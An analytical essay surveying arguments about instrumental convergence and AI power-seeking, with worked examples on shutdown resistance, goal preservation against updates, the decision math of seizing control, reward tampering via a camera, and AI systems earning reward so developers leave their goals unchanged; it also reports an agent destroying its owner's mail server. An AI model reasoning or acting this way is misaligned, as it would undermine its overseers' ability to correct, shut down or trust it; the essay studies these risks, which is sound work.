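Suppose a robot gardener must choose between two positions. In one, it can grow roses or tulips. In the other, it can also leave the soil bare. If it likes bare soil best, it will take the position with three options. Otherwise, the extra option doesn't matter to it, and Tarsney assumes that it picks a position at random. If it never values two outcomes equally, it will take the position with more options two thirds of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2).

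An agent with more power in every direction is better able to bring about any outcome, which is roughly what money or energy provides. Suppose a small budget lets the gardener give its favourite outcome a 50 per cent chance, leaving 25 per cent for each of the other two. A large budget lets it raise the favourite to 70 per cent and cut the others to 15 per cent each. Any gardener that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes will prefer the large budget.

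The system will also take a risk to get the large budget. If it values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the small budget is worth 0.625 to it and the large one 0.775, so it will accept up to about a 19 per cent chance of its worst outcome in exchange for the large budget. By contrast, a gardener that likes roses best will take no risk to add bare soil to its options.

Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but Tarsney uses an example to show why the guarantee is then weaker. One path gives a 1/2 chance of roses, a 1/3 chance of tulips and a 1/6 chance of bare soil. The other path offers a choice of two lotteries, one with the chances of roses and tulips swapped, and one with a 2/3 chance of tulips and a 1/6 chance each of roses and bare soil. Although the second path has more options, a gardener that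 prefers roses to tulips will take the first path, and one that prefers tulips will take the second. The extra option is useful only to gardeners that would have taken the second path anyway, so because the two preferences are equally likely, each path is still equally likely to be chosen.

If we idealise a little, survival is a special case of having more options. A destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes, the one that results from its doing nothing. Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, and it has other options too. That assumption isn't quite true if people would treat an idle machine differently from a destroyed one.

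An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, just as some people would hate to be in charge. Tarsney accepts that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent. But if we know nothing about an agent's values, he thinks it is natural to assume that the agent is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. The agent might therefore still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

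### Free information

Information can also give an agent more options. Suppose a delivery robot can take a bridge or a road. The bridge is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and the road is worth 0.5. The robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the bridge is open. If it has to choose now, it will take the bridge, which has an expected value of 0.6. If it can first check whether the bridge is open without losing any value, it will take the bridge when it is open and the road when it isn't, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

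Checking can't reduce the expected value, because the robot could always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway. If *I* is what an agent might learn and *a* is any of its available actions, then

E[max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *I*)] ≥ max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*)

Good's theorem is the result that learning something for free before acting has at least as high an expected value as acting at once. The inequality in the off-switch game has the same form, since a robot that waits learns whether the person wants its plan to go ahead. In Tarsney's terms, an agent that learns something for free keeps every lottery it had and may gain new ones.

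A more accurate world model is itself a convergent instrumental goal. This connects the argument's first two premises, because a goal-directed system has a reason to improve its model even if its developers left it with a poor one. Omohundro expects such systems to get information by trading and using better sensors, but also by spying and breaking in.

This reason applies only to information that could change a decision. If the road were closed for repairs, news about the bridge would be useless to the robot, because it would have to try the bridge anyway. Bostrom also notes that the usual models assume the agent doesn't value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and that others can't see what it knows. If others can see what an agent knows, knowledge may be a disadvantage. For example, robbers have no reason to threaten a clerk if they can see that the clerk doesn't know the safe's combination.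 Getting information also usually takes time or other resources.

### Positions that power cannot rank

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close others, and the gains often don't line up with the losses in the way Tarsney's comparisons require. He proves that no complete ranking, meaning one that can compare any two positions, can predict what random agents will tend to choose. This includes rankings that measure power with a single number, such as one he considers: the highest probability that an agent could give to an event, averaged over all possible events.

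Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can boost any one outcome to a 25 per cent chance, leaving the others with about 8 per cent each.

| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

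The easy-to-please agent takes the veto, while the hard-to-please agent takes the boost. Tarsney's conditions allow for a process that nearly always produces easy-to-please agents, and also for one that nearly always produces hard-to-please agents. A ranking that puts either position higher will therefore give the wrong prediction for one of these processes, and a ranking that treats them as equal will be wrong for both.

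Turner and colleagues' measure has the same problem. It gives every state a number, but the number depends on the range of reward functions one starts from. To predict whether a machine would prefer the veto or the boost, we would need to know something about how its developers trained it and what goals that training tends to produce.

### When nearly any outcome is within reach

The prediction is firmer for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can choose any possible lottery, so it no longer has to choose between a veto and a boost, and no other position can be worth more to it, whatever it values.

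Absolute power is probably unattainable, but falling slightly short of it reduces expected utility only slightly. Suppose an agent could make any one of the ten outcomes 99 per cent likely. For the hard-to-please agent, this power has an expected utility of at least 0.99, compared with 0.25 for the boost, so it would accept a nearly 75 per cent risk of ending up with nothing in order to get it. The easy-to-please agent can already get everything it wants with the veto, so it would take no risk. Tarsney therefore says that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

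He contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power. Trying to gain power there is often risky and may rule out other things an agent could want, such as a quiet private life. If future AI systems operate in a world like that, we may not be able to predict much about what they will do from the fact that power is useful for many goals. We could predict more about a system so capable that nobody else could stop it.

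Someone can have power, in Tarsney's sense, without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and none has lost anything. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, a friend who wanted olives could be sure of getting them only if the others couldn't prevent it.

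## Whether agents would pursue power far enough to do serious harm

An agent can find power useful and still be unwilling to harm anyone to get it. The argument's fifth premise, that the system would pursue power far enough to do serious harm, therefore needs support of its own. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. Many agents would pursue power.
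3. Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad's example of a bank he wouldn't rob helps to separate these claims. He wants a monthly salary, but his other values limit what he will do for money. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they would fail but also because most people find the idea unappealing. The first claim depends only on what money can buy. The second also depends on what else the agent values and what it would have to give up. The third depends on how much damage the agent would accept to the other things it values.

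People often defend the third claim by arguing that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad expects some failures, but points out that a system which slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals and do little harm. He describes two kinds of error that could lead a system to disempower humanity. Suppose a system would gain 10 by doing so, and ought to count humanity's disempowerment as a loss of 1,000. In what Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, training leaves the system counting the loss as only 5, so it goes ahead. In what he calls rapid swamping, the system counts the loss as 1,000 but values each new factory at 1 and has room to build 5,000 of them, which outweighs the loss. A system could make this second error while caring about people a good deal, and the error would matter more as the system became able to build more.

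### What the theorems leave open

The theorems of Turner and colleagues show that most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards make it best for the agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that this does not establish the third claim. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that already wanted to take control of the world, but not why it wanted control. In the theorems, an agent gains power whenever it gets into a better position to achieve its goals, so an agent that wanted to save whales could gain power by learning more about them.

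His second objection is that the same counting can support the opposite conclusion. In the earlier example, one of the five end states was shutdown, and staying on was best for 80 per cent of random goals. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The machine can move freely between these states, counting sheep in one and perhaps goats in another, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has 96 states and there are four others, a state in Dreamland will be best for 96 per cent of random goals. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most machines would then choose to enter Dreamland and stay there harmlessly forever.

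A defender can reply that a sophisticated machine would recognize that counting sheep is much like counting goats, and would value the two about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but the reply gives up the way of counting states that produced the original result. If 96 states can count as one, we need to know what the machine values before we can count anything. A better reply is that no real Dreamland would be isolated from the rest of the world. A machine that valued counting sheep would still need electricity, and would have a reason to protect its supply.

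Thorstad's third objection is that facts about rearranged goals are weak evidence of which goals an agent is likely to have. He considers whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. But his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others, so it doesn't follow that he had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would have raised his chance. Training might also make some goals far more likely than others in a machine, though the objection then depends on the training being good enough.

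*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) adds that agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity would be too sophisticated to fit the simple reinforcement learning model used in the theorems. This objection is weaker, because the model, a Markov decision process, describes the agent's problem and leaves open how the agent thinks. A very sophisticated mind could still follow the best policy for that problem. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, who will at least try to choose good rewards.

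### From possible plans to chosen plans

Alexander Turner, the theorems' lead author, argued in 2026 that nobody can predict dangerous behaviour from the set of possible plans alone. The world determines which plans would work, and an AI then picks among them according to how it makes decisions. If the best safe plan for a task has an 80 per cent chance of success and the best dangerous plan has a 95 per cent chance, a system that picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose the dangerous one. A system that first discards dangerous plans will choose the safe one, even though it is 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. If no safe plan could work, the danger would come from attempting the task at all.

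Turner disputed the idea that most plans for achieving something very difficult are dangerous, whatever kind of AI carries them out. He argued that any claim about what "most plans" would do depends on some way of drawing plans from the possible ones, such as favouring short ones, and so already assumes something about how an AI generates and selects plans. He wasn't arguing that advanced AI would be safe.

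Some defenders of the counting approach answer by comparing plans to arrangements of gas molecules in two connected containers. Nearly every arrangement puts about half the molecules in each container, so someone who closes the opening between them can expect a roughly even split, although a device that opened and shut it at the right moments could produce an uneven one. Similarly, dangerous plans might be so common among successful ones that a count gives a good first guess. But training is meant to work like the device, by making some plans much more likely than others, so the guess is only as good as our reasons for thinking that training does a poor job of favoring safe plans.

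### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow sets these doubts aside and supposes that an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has random desires. She is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, and knowing how much she likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much she likes any other. If she makes a single choice between two actions with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. In that case, instrumental reasoning alone does not make her more likely to favor survival or resources.

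When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. For example, suppose she can press one of three buttons. Two lead to known outcomes, and the third leads to one of four other outcomes with equal probability. The value of the third button is the average of the values of its four outcomes, so it is less likely than the value of either other button to be very high or very low. If the values she places on outcomes follow a bell curve, she will press each of the first two buttons about 36 per cent of the time and the third about 28 per cent.

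He also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep her present desires and later choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose the second prize. Even if she cares about the change itself, two of the three outcomes require her to keep her desires, so she will keep them two times out of three.

The third bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia is offered one of ten different prizes each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will turn down the first prize nine times out of ten. But this isn't a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines that she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Because playing leads to more possible choices, a Sia who makes a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

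Gallow concludes that these biases only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. Wiping out humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents force decisions on her, and might leave more to chance. Even if she were somewhat more likely to destroy humanity than to take up gardening, she might be unlikely to do either. Similarly, people asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but few will pick 500,000,000.

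A commenter on Gallow's draft objects that comparing two complete plans can hide what most of the best plans have in common. In the ten-prize example, each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, yet nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. The commenter suggests a world in which an agent can make small changes directly, or first improve its technology and then make larger ones. For example, an agent might have 100 moves, each of which can change some quantity by 0.01, for a total of 1. If it spends its first move on a better tool, each remaining move can change the quantity by 0.1, for a total of 9.9. Every agent that wants a change larger than 1 should start with the tool, whichever direction it prefers.

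Gallow replied that he didn't know what random desires would favour in the commenter's world, because the bias towards more choices and the bias against chance might favour opposite actions. The tool example removes that conflict by making the tool easy to get and reliable. If real technology is like that, power-seeking will be more common than Gallow's three biases suggest. But that premise is an assumption about the world and doesn't follow from rationality alone. It also leaves open whether the agent would take the tool from someone else.

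### A reason to seek resources

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up her umbrella because doing so promotes her goal. She has no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes or she wants to get wet. In Sharadin's reconstruction, Bostrom argues that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them.

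The argument therefore depends on what "promote" means. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how an action fits a goal, and concludes that accepting either kind would undermine the argument. The probability accounts seem to suit Bostrom, who writes about raising the chances that an agent achieves its goal, but they require a choice of what to compare those chances with. For example, buying a factory makes paperclips more likely than doing nothing would, but may make them less likely than renting one would.

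Defenders can avoid the word "promotion" by working with expected utility, as Tarsney does, because an agent that compares all its options doesn't need a separate account of promotion. Even then, the original conclusion would be too weak to support the third claim, because an agent can have a reason to do something and a better reason not to. For example, the woman with the umbrella may keep it closed because she needs both hands to carry a child.

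### Whether an agent would keep its goals

Goal preservation matters to the argument because an agent that lets people change its goals is easier to correct. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose the coffee robot's owners will install an update overnight that gives it the goal of watering plants instead. The robot could block the update without losing anything. If it doesn't, it will fetch no coffee tomorrow, but by then fetching coffee won't be its goal, so on their view it makes no mistake by allowing the update.

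Critics reply that the robot makes its mistake tonight, because it still wants to fetch coffee tomorrow and is turning down something it needs to do so. Someone who wants to catch a train tomorrow but must buy the ticket today would make the same mistake by staying at home.

The two sides disagree about which goal the robot should use to judge the future. If it uses tonight's goal, blocking the update scores 1 and allowing it scores 0. If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, a day of coffee and a day of watering plants both score 1, and it has no reason to block the update. But a robot that judged the future this second way would also have a reason to give itself a goal it couldn't fail to achieve.

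Southan and colleagues therefore have a point about the word "rational", but it provides little protection. The chess program scores future positions with its current formula, and a machine that planned its own future in the same way would protect its goals. Southan and colleagues don't claim that machines will abandon their goals. Whether developers will build machines that plan this way is an engineering question.

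### How strongly an agent must want power

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines how humanity could survive extremely powerful AI. In one scenario, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. The philosophers doubt this will happen, partly because of instrumental convergence.

Svarc (2025) replies in *Defending Alignment* that instrumental convergence leaves open how strongly a system would want power. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. Svarc argues that to predict the destruction of humanity, one would have to show something much stronger, that for a wide range of goals, seeking power even if it destroyed humanity would be the best way for a system to achieve everything it cares about, taken together.

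He also compares AI systems to nation-states, which have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict. Before concluding from these traits that nation-states will destroy humanity, we would want to hear about a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of particular leaders.

Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this, but argue that states deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, while people might be unable to deter an AI far more powerful than they are. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, and think that states pose a serious risk of extinction over that time too. They add that people might treat AI systems badly, by constantly destroying and replacing them, taking what they produce and frustrating their goals. A system treated this way would have more to gain from taking power.

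Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* helps to show how these considerations combine. He names four things that affect whether an AI would take power: how satisfied it is with its best cooperative option, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how averse it is to the means. Suppose a system values cooperating at 90, successfully seizing control at 100 and failing at 0. If its chance of success is *p* and its aversion to the means costs it *c*, it will try to seize control when

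100*p* − *c* > 90

The agent will try if it has a 95 per cent chance of success and *c* is less than 5, but at 85 per cent it won't try even if it has no objection to the means. If poor treatment lowered the value of cooperating from 90 to 40, it would try with a 60 per cent chance of success even if *c* were 10.

Svarc's father is satisfied with what he has and dislikes the means of getting more, whereas Cappelen and colleagues describe a system that is almost certain to succeed or whose life without power is bad. Their reply makes catastrophe easier to imagine, but instrumental convergence then explains only part of the risk. They divide the rest of the argument into three questions: how likely a system is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If the probabilities were 80, 50 and 25 per cent, the risk by this route would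 be 10 per cent. A risk of a few percentage points is enough for their argument, because they claim only that these considerations make success at alignment less likely. People could also reduce the second probability by treating AI systems better.

### Goals that are satisfied easily or soon

An agent that can get nearly everything it wants by cooperating has little reason to risk trying to take control. If the system in the example valued cooperation at 99.9, it would try only if its chance of success were above 99.9 per cent.

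Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that real systems would be so content. In a passage Carlsmith quotes from their book, they argue that an AI with a complicated mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that the AI can never fully satisfy it and could always get slightly more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. This is likely if the AI has many independent preferences, even if each one is unlikely to be open-ended. For example, if an AI has 100 such preferences and each has a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is more than 99 per cent.

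Carlsmith questions whether AIs will have so many separate preferences. More importantly, he notes that one open-ended preference gives a system only some reason to take control, and that this reason must still outweigh its aversion to the means and to the risk of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion follows if taking over has almost no downside for the system, so that *p* is 1 and *c* is 0 in the example. Any gain is then enough. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor assumption for systems of intermediate ability, and he hopes those systems will help people make later ones safe.

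An agent's time horizon also matters, because acquiring power usually takes time. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery. A longer horizon can make seizing power worthwhile. Consider a machine that can either make 10 paperclips a day or spend 30 days taking over a factory and then make 100 a day. If it cares only about the next 30 days, it will leave the factory alone and make 300 paperclips, since the takeover would produce none in that time. If it cares about the next 60 days, it will take over the factory, which yields 3,000 paperclips instead of 600. The takeover produces more paperclips for any horizon longer than about 33 days.

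Carlsmith thinks that systems that pursue only short-term results could do a lot of useful work, such as monitoring other AIs for suspicious behaviour. He accepts that companies will also want systems that pursue results over years, but sees no clear commercial reason to build ones with goals for the entire future of the universe. Avoiding such goals may not help much, since a system planning over years would still have time to gain power in many ways and use it. He places more hope in systems that pursue long-term results only when someone instructs them to, and that also follow instructions limiting how they do it.

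### Refusing certain means

Unlike a goal, a refusal applies only to what the agent does now. An agent whose goal is to minimise the number of lies will tell one lie now to prevent five later. An agent that refuses to lie will tell the truth now, even if it predicts that it will tell five lies later as a result. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI to follow its present instructions, not to maximise the amount of instruction-following in the world, so it would follow them even when they will lead to its being shut down and unable to follow any more.

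Carlsmith argues that an AI needs much less than perfect values to refuse safely. If a superintelligence were going to reshape the world according to its values without accepting correction, even a small flaw in them might be disastrous. A system that refuses to seize control only needs to refuse in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and its reasons for refusing can be strange. Carlsmith imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour in training but differs from honesty in some cases. The second AI is safe if it would not seize power in any of those cases. He compares this to software that recognises cats reliably enough for ordinary use, although specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool it.

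Refusals may be necessary even for an AI with excellent values. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument applies even to an AI with perfect long-term goals, since it could achieve them better if it ran the world. Such an AI might produce a wonderful future, but people would still have lost control of it.

An agent that refuses to lie may find a way to take power without lying, a difficulty known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. If a set of refusals has a 99 per cent chance of ruling out any given route to power, and the chances are independent, it has a 97 per cent chance of ruling out all of three routes but less than a 1 per cent chance of ruling out all of 500. The refusals are much more likely to rule out every route if the agent has grasped the general idea behind them, because it will then recognise new routes as the kind of thing it refuses to do. Carlsmith also recommends using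 security and monitoring to limit the number of routes, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the agent's motives.

How strongly an agent weighs its refusals also matters. A large enough gain will outweigh refusals that are too weak, while absolute ones may make the agent obsess over the slightest chance of breaking a rule, or leave it no acceptable option when two rules conflict. Carlsmith therefore prefers strong but finite refusals. The refusals must also cover delegation, since an AI that won't lie might otherwise build another AI to lie for it.

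Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will tend to act as if they were maximising a single consistent utility function, because others could exploit them if they didn't. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each exchange and end up where it started. Carlsmith replies that an agent which refuses to lie needn't have circular preferences. Even if refusing puts it at a disadvantage, the disadvantage may be too small to make it start lying. He gives more weight to the simpler worry that a system told to make money without breaking the law will often find that the law is an obstacle to making money.

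Carlsmith still thinks that relying on the refusals of smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, but he claims that it could work and that strange motives alone don't show that it would fail.

### Whether caring a little is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares see the danger as a superintelligence's indifference to people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they argue that even a superintelligence that cared slightly about people would have to care in exactly the right way to set aside a small part of the universe for them.

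They consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe's resources to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first one anyone makes for everyone to die. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. The AI's other preferences could also interfere. Many people who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to alter us first.

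These examples give reason to doubt that a small amount of goodwill in an AI would be enough. They are weaker evidence of how likely such misunderstandings are, because a list of ways an AI could misunderstand a phrase doesn't show how often a system trained on human language would do so. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the examples as predictions. They also accept that people could in principle build an AI that does what they mean without listing every human value, but they think this is far beyond current methods.

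Yudkowsky and Soares are partly addressing a different question from Carlsmith's. They ask what the world would be like after a superintelligence had reshaped it to suit its preferences, while Carlsmith asks whether an AI would refuse to take control. An AI with alien preferences could still leave people in charge if it reliably refused. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such refusals to fail as AIs become more capable. They describe a willingness to accept correction as a kind of injury to an AI's ability to steer the world, and think it would be difficult to maintain. If they are right, a system could behave safely for years while seizing control was difficult, then stop behaving safely once it became easy.

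## How a more accurate model changes the harm an agent does

Whether a system tries to seize control depends partly on its estimate of its chance of success, which may be wrong. A more accurate world model would correct that estimate, which could make the attempt look either worse or better to the system. Keeping the system's goal fixed and changing only its model helps show which.

### One decision with better and worse models

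Suppose an AI system runs a farm and shares a river with its neighbours. If it uses only its own share of the water, the harvest is worth 10 to it. It could instead dam the river and take all the water, for a harvest worth 30 if the dam held and 0 if the neighbours broke it. The dam would ruin the neighbours' crops either way, and a system that cares about the neighbours counts this as a loss of 20.

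| What the system cares about | True chance that the dam works | Chance the system believes | Expected value of the dam | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its harvest | 20% | 20% | 6 | Uses its share |
| Its harvest | 20% | 50% | 15 | Builds the dam |
| Its harvest | 60% | 60% | 18 | Builds the dam |
| Its harvest and the neighbours, knowing about their crops | 60% | 60% | −2 | Uses its share |
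| Its harvest and the neighbours, not knowing about their crops | 60% | 60% | 18 | Builds the dam |

A system that cares only about its harvest builds the dam whenever it puts the chance of success above one third. If the true chance is 20 per cent, correcting an estimate above one third stops the system from building, which protects the neighbours from an attempt that would probably fail. If the true chance is 60 per cent, correcting an estimate of 20 per cent leads the system to build the dam when it would otherwise have left the river alone.

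Whether accuracy makes this indifferent system more harmful depends on how often it gets a good opportunity. Suppose it runs 100 farms, and a dam has a 60 per cent chance of working at half of them and a 20 per cent chance at the rest. If the system can't tell the farms apart, it puts the chance at 40 per cent everywhere, expects 12 from each dam and builds all 100. If it can tell them apart, it builds only 50. But if only 10 farms offer the 60 per cent chance, the less-informed system puts the chance at 24 per cent, expects 7.2 from each dam and builds none, while the better-informed system builds 10. Good opportunities for an AI system to seize something important are probably rare, so the second case may be more realistic.

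A better model can also reveal plans that harm nobody. If the system finds a way to water its crops that makes its share worth 20, it will prefer that to a dam worth 18. The neighbours would still be safe only by luck, because the system would go back to the dam if the dam's chance of success rose above two thirds.

Accuracy helps more reliably when the system would want to avoid a harm but doesn't foresee it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that was keeping a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, but instead it destroyed its own mail server, without realising that its owner would then be unable to use it. With a more accurate model, the agent would have foreseen this, but it would still have had to decide whether to put its owner's instructions above the other person's secret.

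As in earlier examples, giving a little weight to a harm may not be enough to prevent it. If the farm system counted the loss of the neighbours' crops as only 5, it would still build the dam.

### Goals that a better model no longer contains

In these examples the goal stayed the same while the model improved. But designers often have to define a goal in terms of what the model represents. When an agent replaces its model, the old goal may not be well defined in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. The paper gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent learns quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

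The same thing could happen on the farm. Suppose the designers attach the loss of 20 to a state in the model labelled "neighbours' crops ruined". The system then learns a better model, which tracks soil moisture and plant growth at thousands of points and has no state with that label. Unless something transfers the loss to the new model, the system will predict the damage more accurately but give it no weight. It will again expect 18 from the dam and build it.

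De Blanc proposed translating the goal by matching each state in the new model to states in the old one. If φ(*s*′ | *s*) is how strongly new state *s* matches old state *s*′, the value of *s* is

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*s*′ | *s*) × U_old(*s*′)

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find a good match, a program checks how well each model can stand in for the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also checks that the two models predict similar observations.

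De Blanc tested his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. This was an easy case, because the agent could see when it was at either end. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

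The problem may be less severe for systems whose goals are not stored as a formula. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex and too implicit to reduce to a single utility function. Living things have many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different aspects of a situation. A system with values of this kind might lose some of them when its model changed, but probably not all at once. For example, people still wanted warm rooms after they learned that atoms were not what they had thought.

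There is also some reason to expect important concepts to survive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect language models' concepts of the user, the developer and the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers in training) to get sharper as models become more capable, because any capable model has reason to represent them. If so, a goal of helping the user would keep its meaning. But a sharper concept of the grader would also make it easier for a model to aim at getting high scores from the grader instead.

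### Agents that learn where their reward comes from

Designers could avoid ontological crises by defining the goal in terms of a signal the agent receives, since every new model still has to predict that signal. De Blanc rejected this solution because the agent might manipulate the signal. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne later argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do so, and that this could be catastrophic.

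Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent could believe that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, because the two numbers have always been the same.

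The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will follow the paper. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and make sure that nobody can interfere. Cohen expects it to keep using resources to make interference even slightly less likely, to the point of defending itself against comets. The argument rests on six assumptions:

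1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and gathers information when that is worth the cost.
3. It isn't strongly biased towards believing that the reward comes from the box.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
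6. It can beat less capable agents, including people, if they compete with it for that control.

The agent is worse for us because it correctly learns that its reward comes from the camera. If it wrongly believed that the reward came from the box, it would try to improve the world.

An agent that plans further ahead has more reason to run the test. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 a day, controlling the camera would earn 1 a day, and the test takes a day in which the agent earns nothing. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, the test adds an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, for each day that follows. The total exceeds the 0.6 lost during the test if more than 15 days follow, ignoring the effort of gaining control. An agent that cares only about today's reward will never run the test. Cohen regards such short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem,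 though he warns that an agent rewarded for the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour.

He also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. Some plausible model will predict disaster for almost any drastic new plan, so the agent avoids such plans. He thinks a chess program would be safe, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes Earth and a computer simulating chess.

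One might try to teach the agent that the sheet of paper doesn't count towards its reward, by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to cancel the reward. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Another common safeguard is to penalise an agent for departing from a model of how a trusted person would act. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2025) shows that this safeguard becomes unreliable for advanced agents when that model is a prediction learned from data.

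Alexander Turner disputes the assumption that the agent would be trying to get reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and put it away. The robot may later learn how the button works and realise that it could press the button itself. But it would also realise that doing so would train it to press the button and neglect rubbish, so it would leave the button alone because it cares about putting rubbish away.

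On this view, an agent that models the reward process more accurately gains no reason to interfere with it, and may even gain a reason not to. Turner, like Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that evolution didn't produce people who care mainly about reproducing. He allows that reward could become one of an agent's weaker goals. A later note limits the essay to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without planning with a world model.

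Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what raises the score and then do it. He also thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it learns only from what has happened. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. An engineer with a good world model could train an agent on imagined situations in which its habits don't earn reward, and so remove habits that evolution would have left in place.

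*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training may not determine what an AI wants. Its premise is that a motive gains influence when the behaviour it produces earns reward. An AI that writes code and earns reward for passing tests might want the reward itself. It might instead want something far in the future, such as paperclips, and earn reward so that its developers will deploy it without changing its goals. Or it might have a collection of narrow motives, each suited to one kind of test. All three could earn the highest possible reward. An AI that wanted to do what its developers intended would earn less wherever a faulty test rewarded the wrong answer.

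*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that these motives can look the same in training and lead to very different behaviour afterwards. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.
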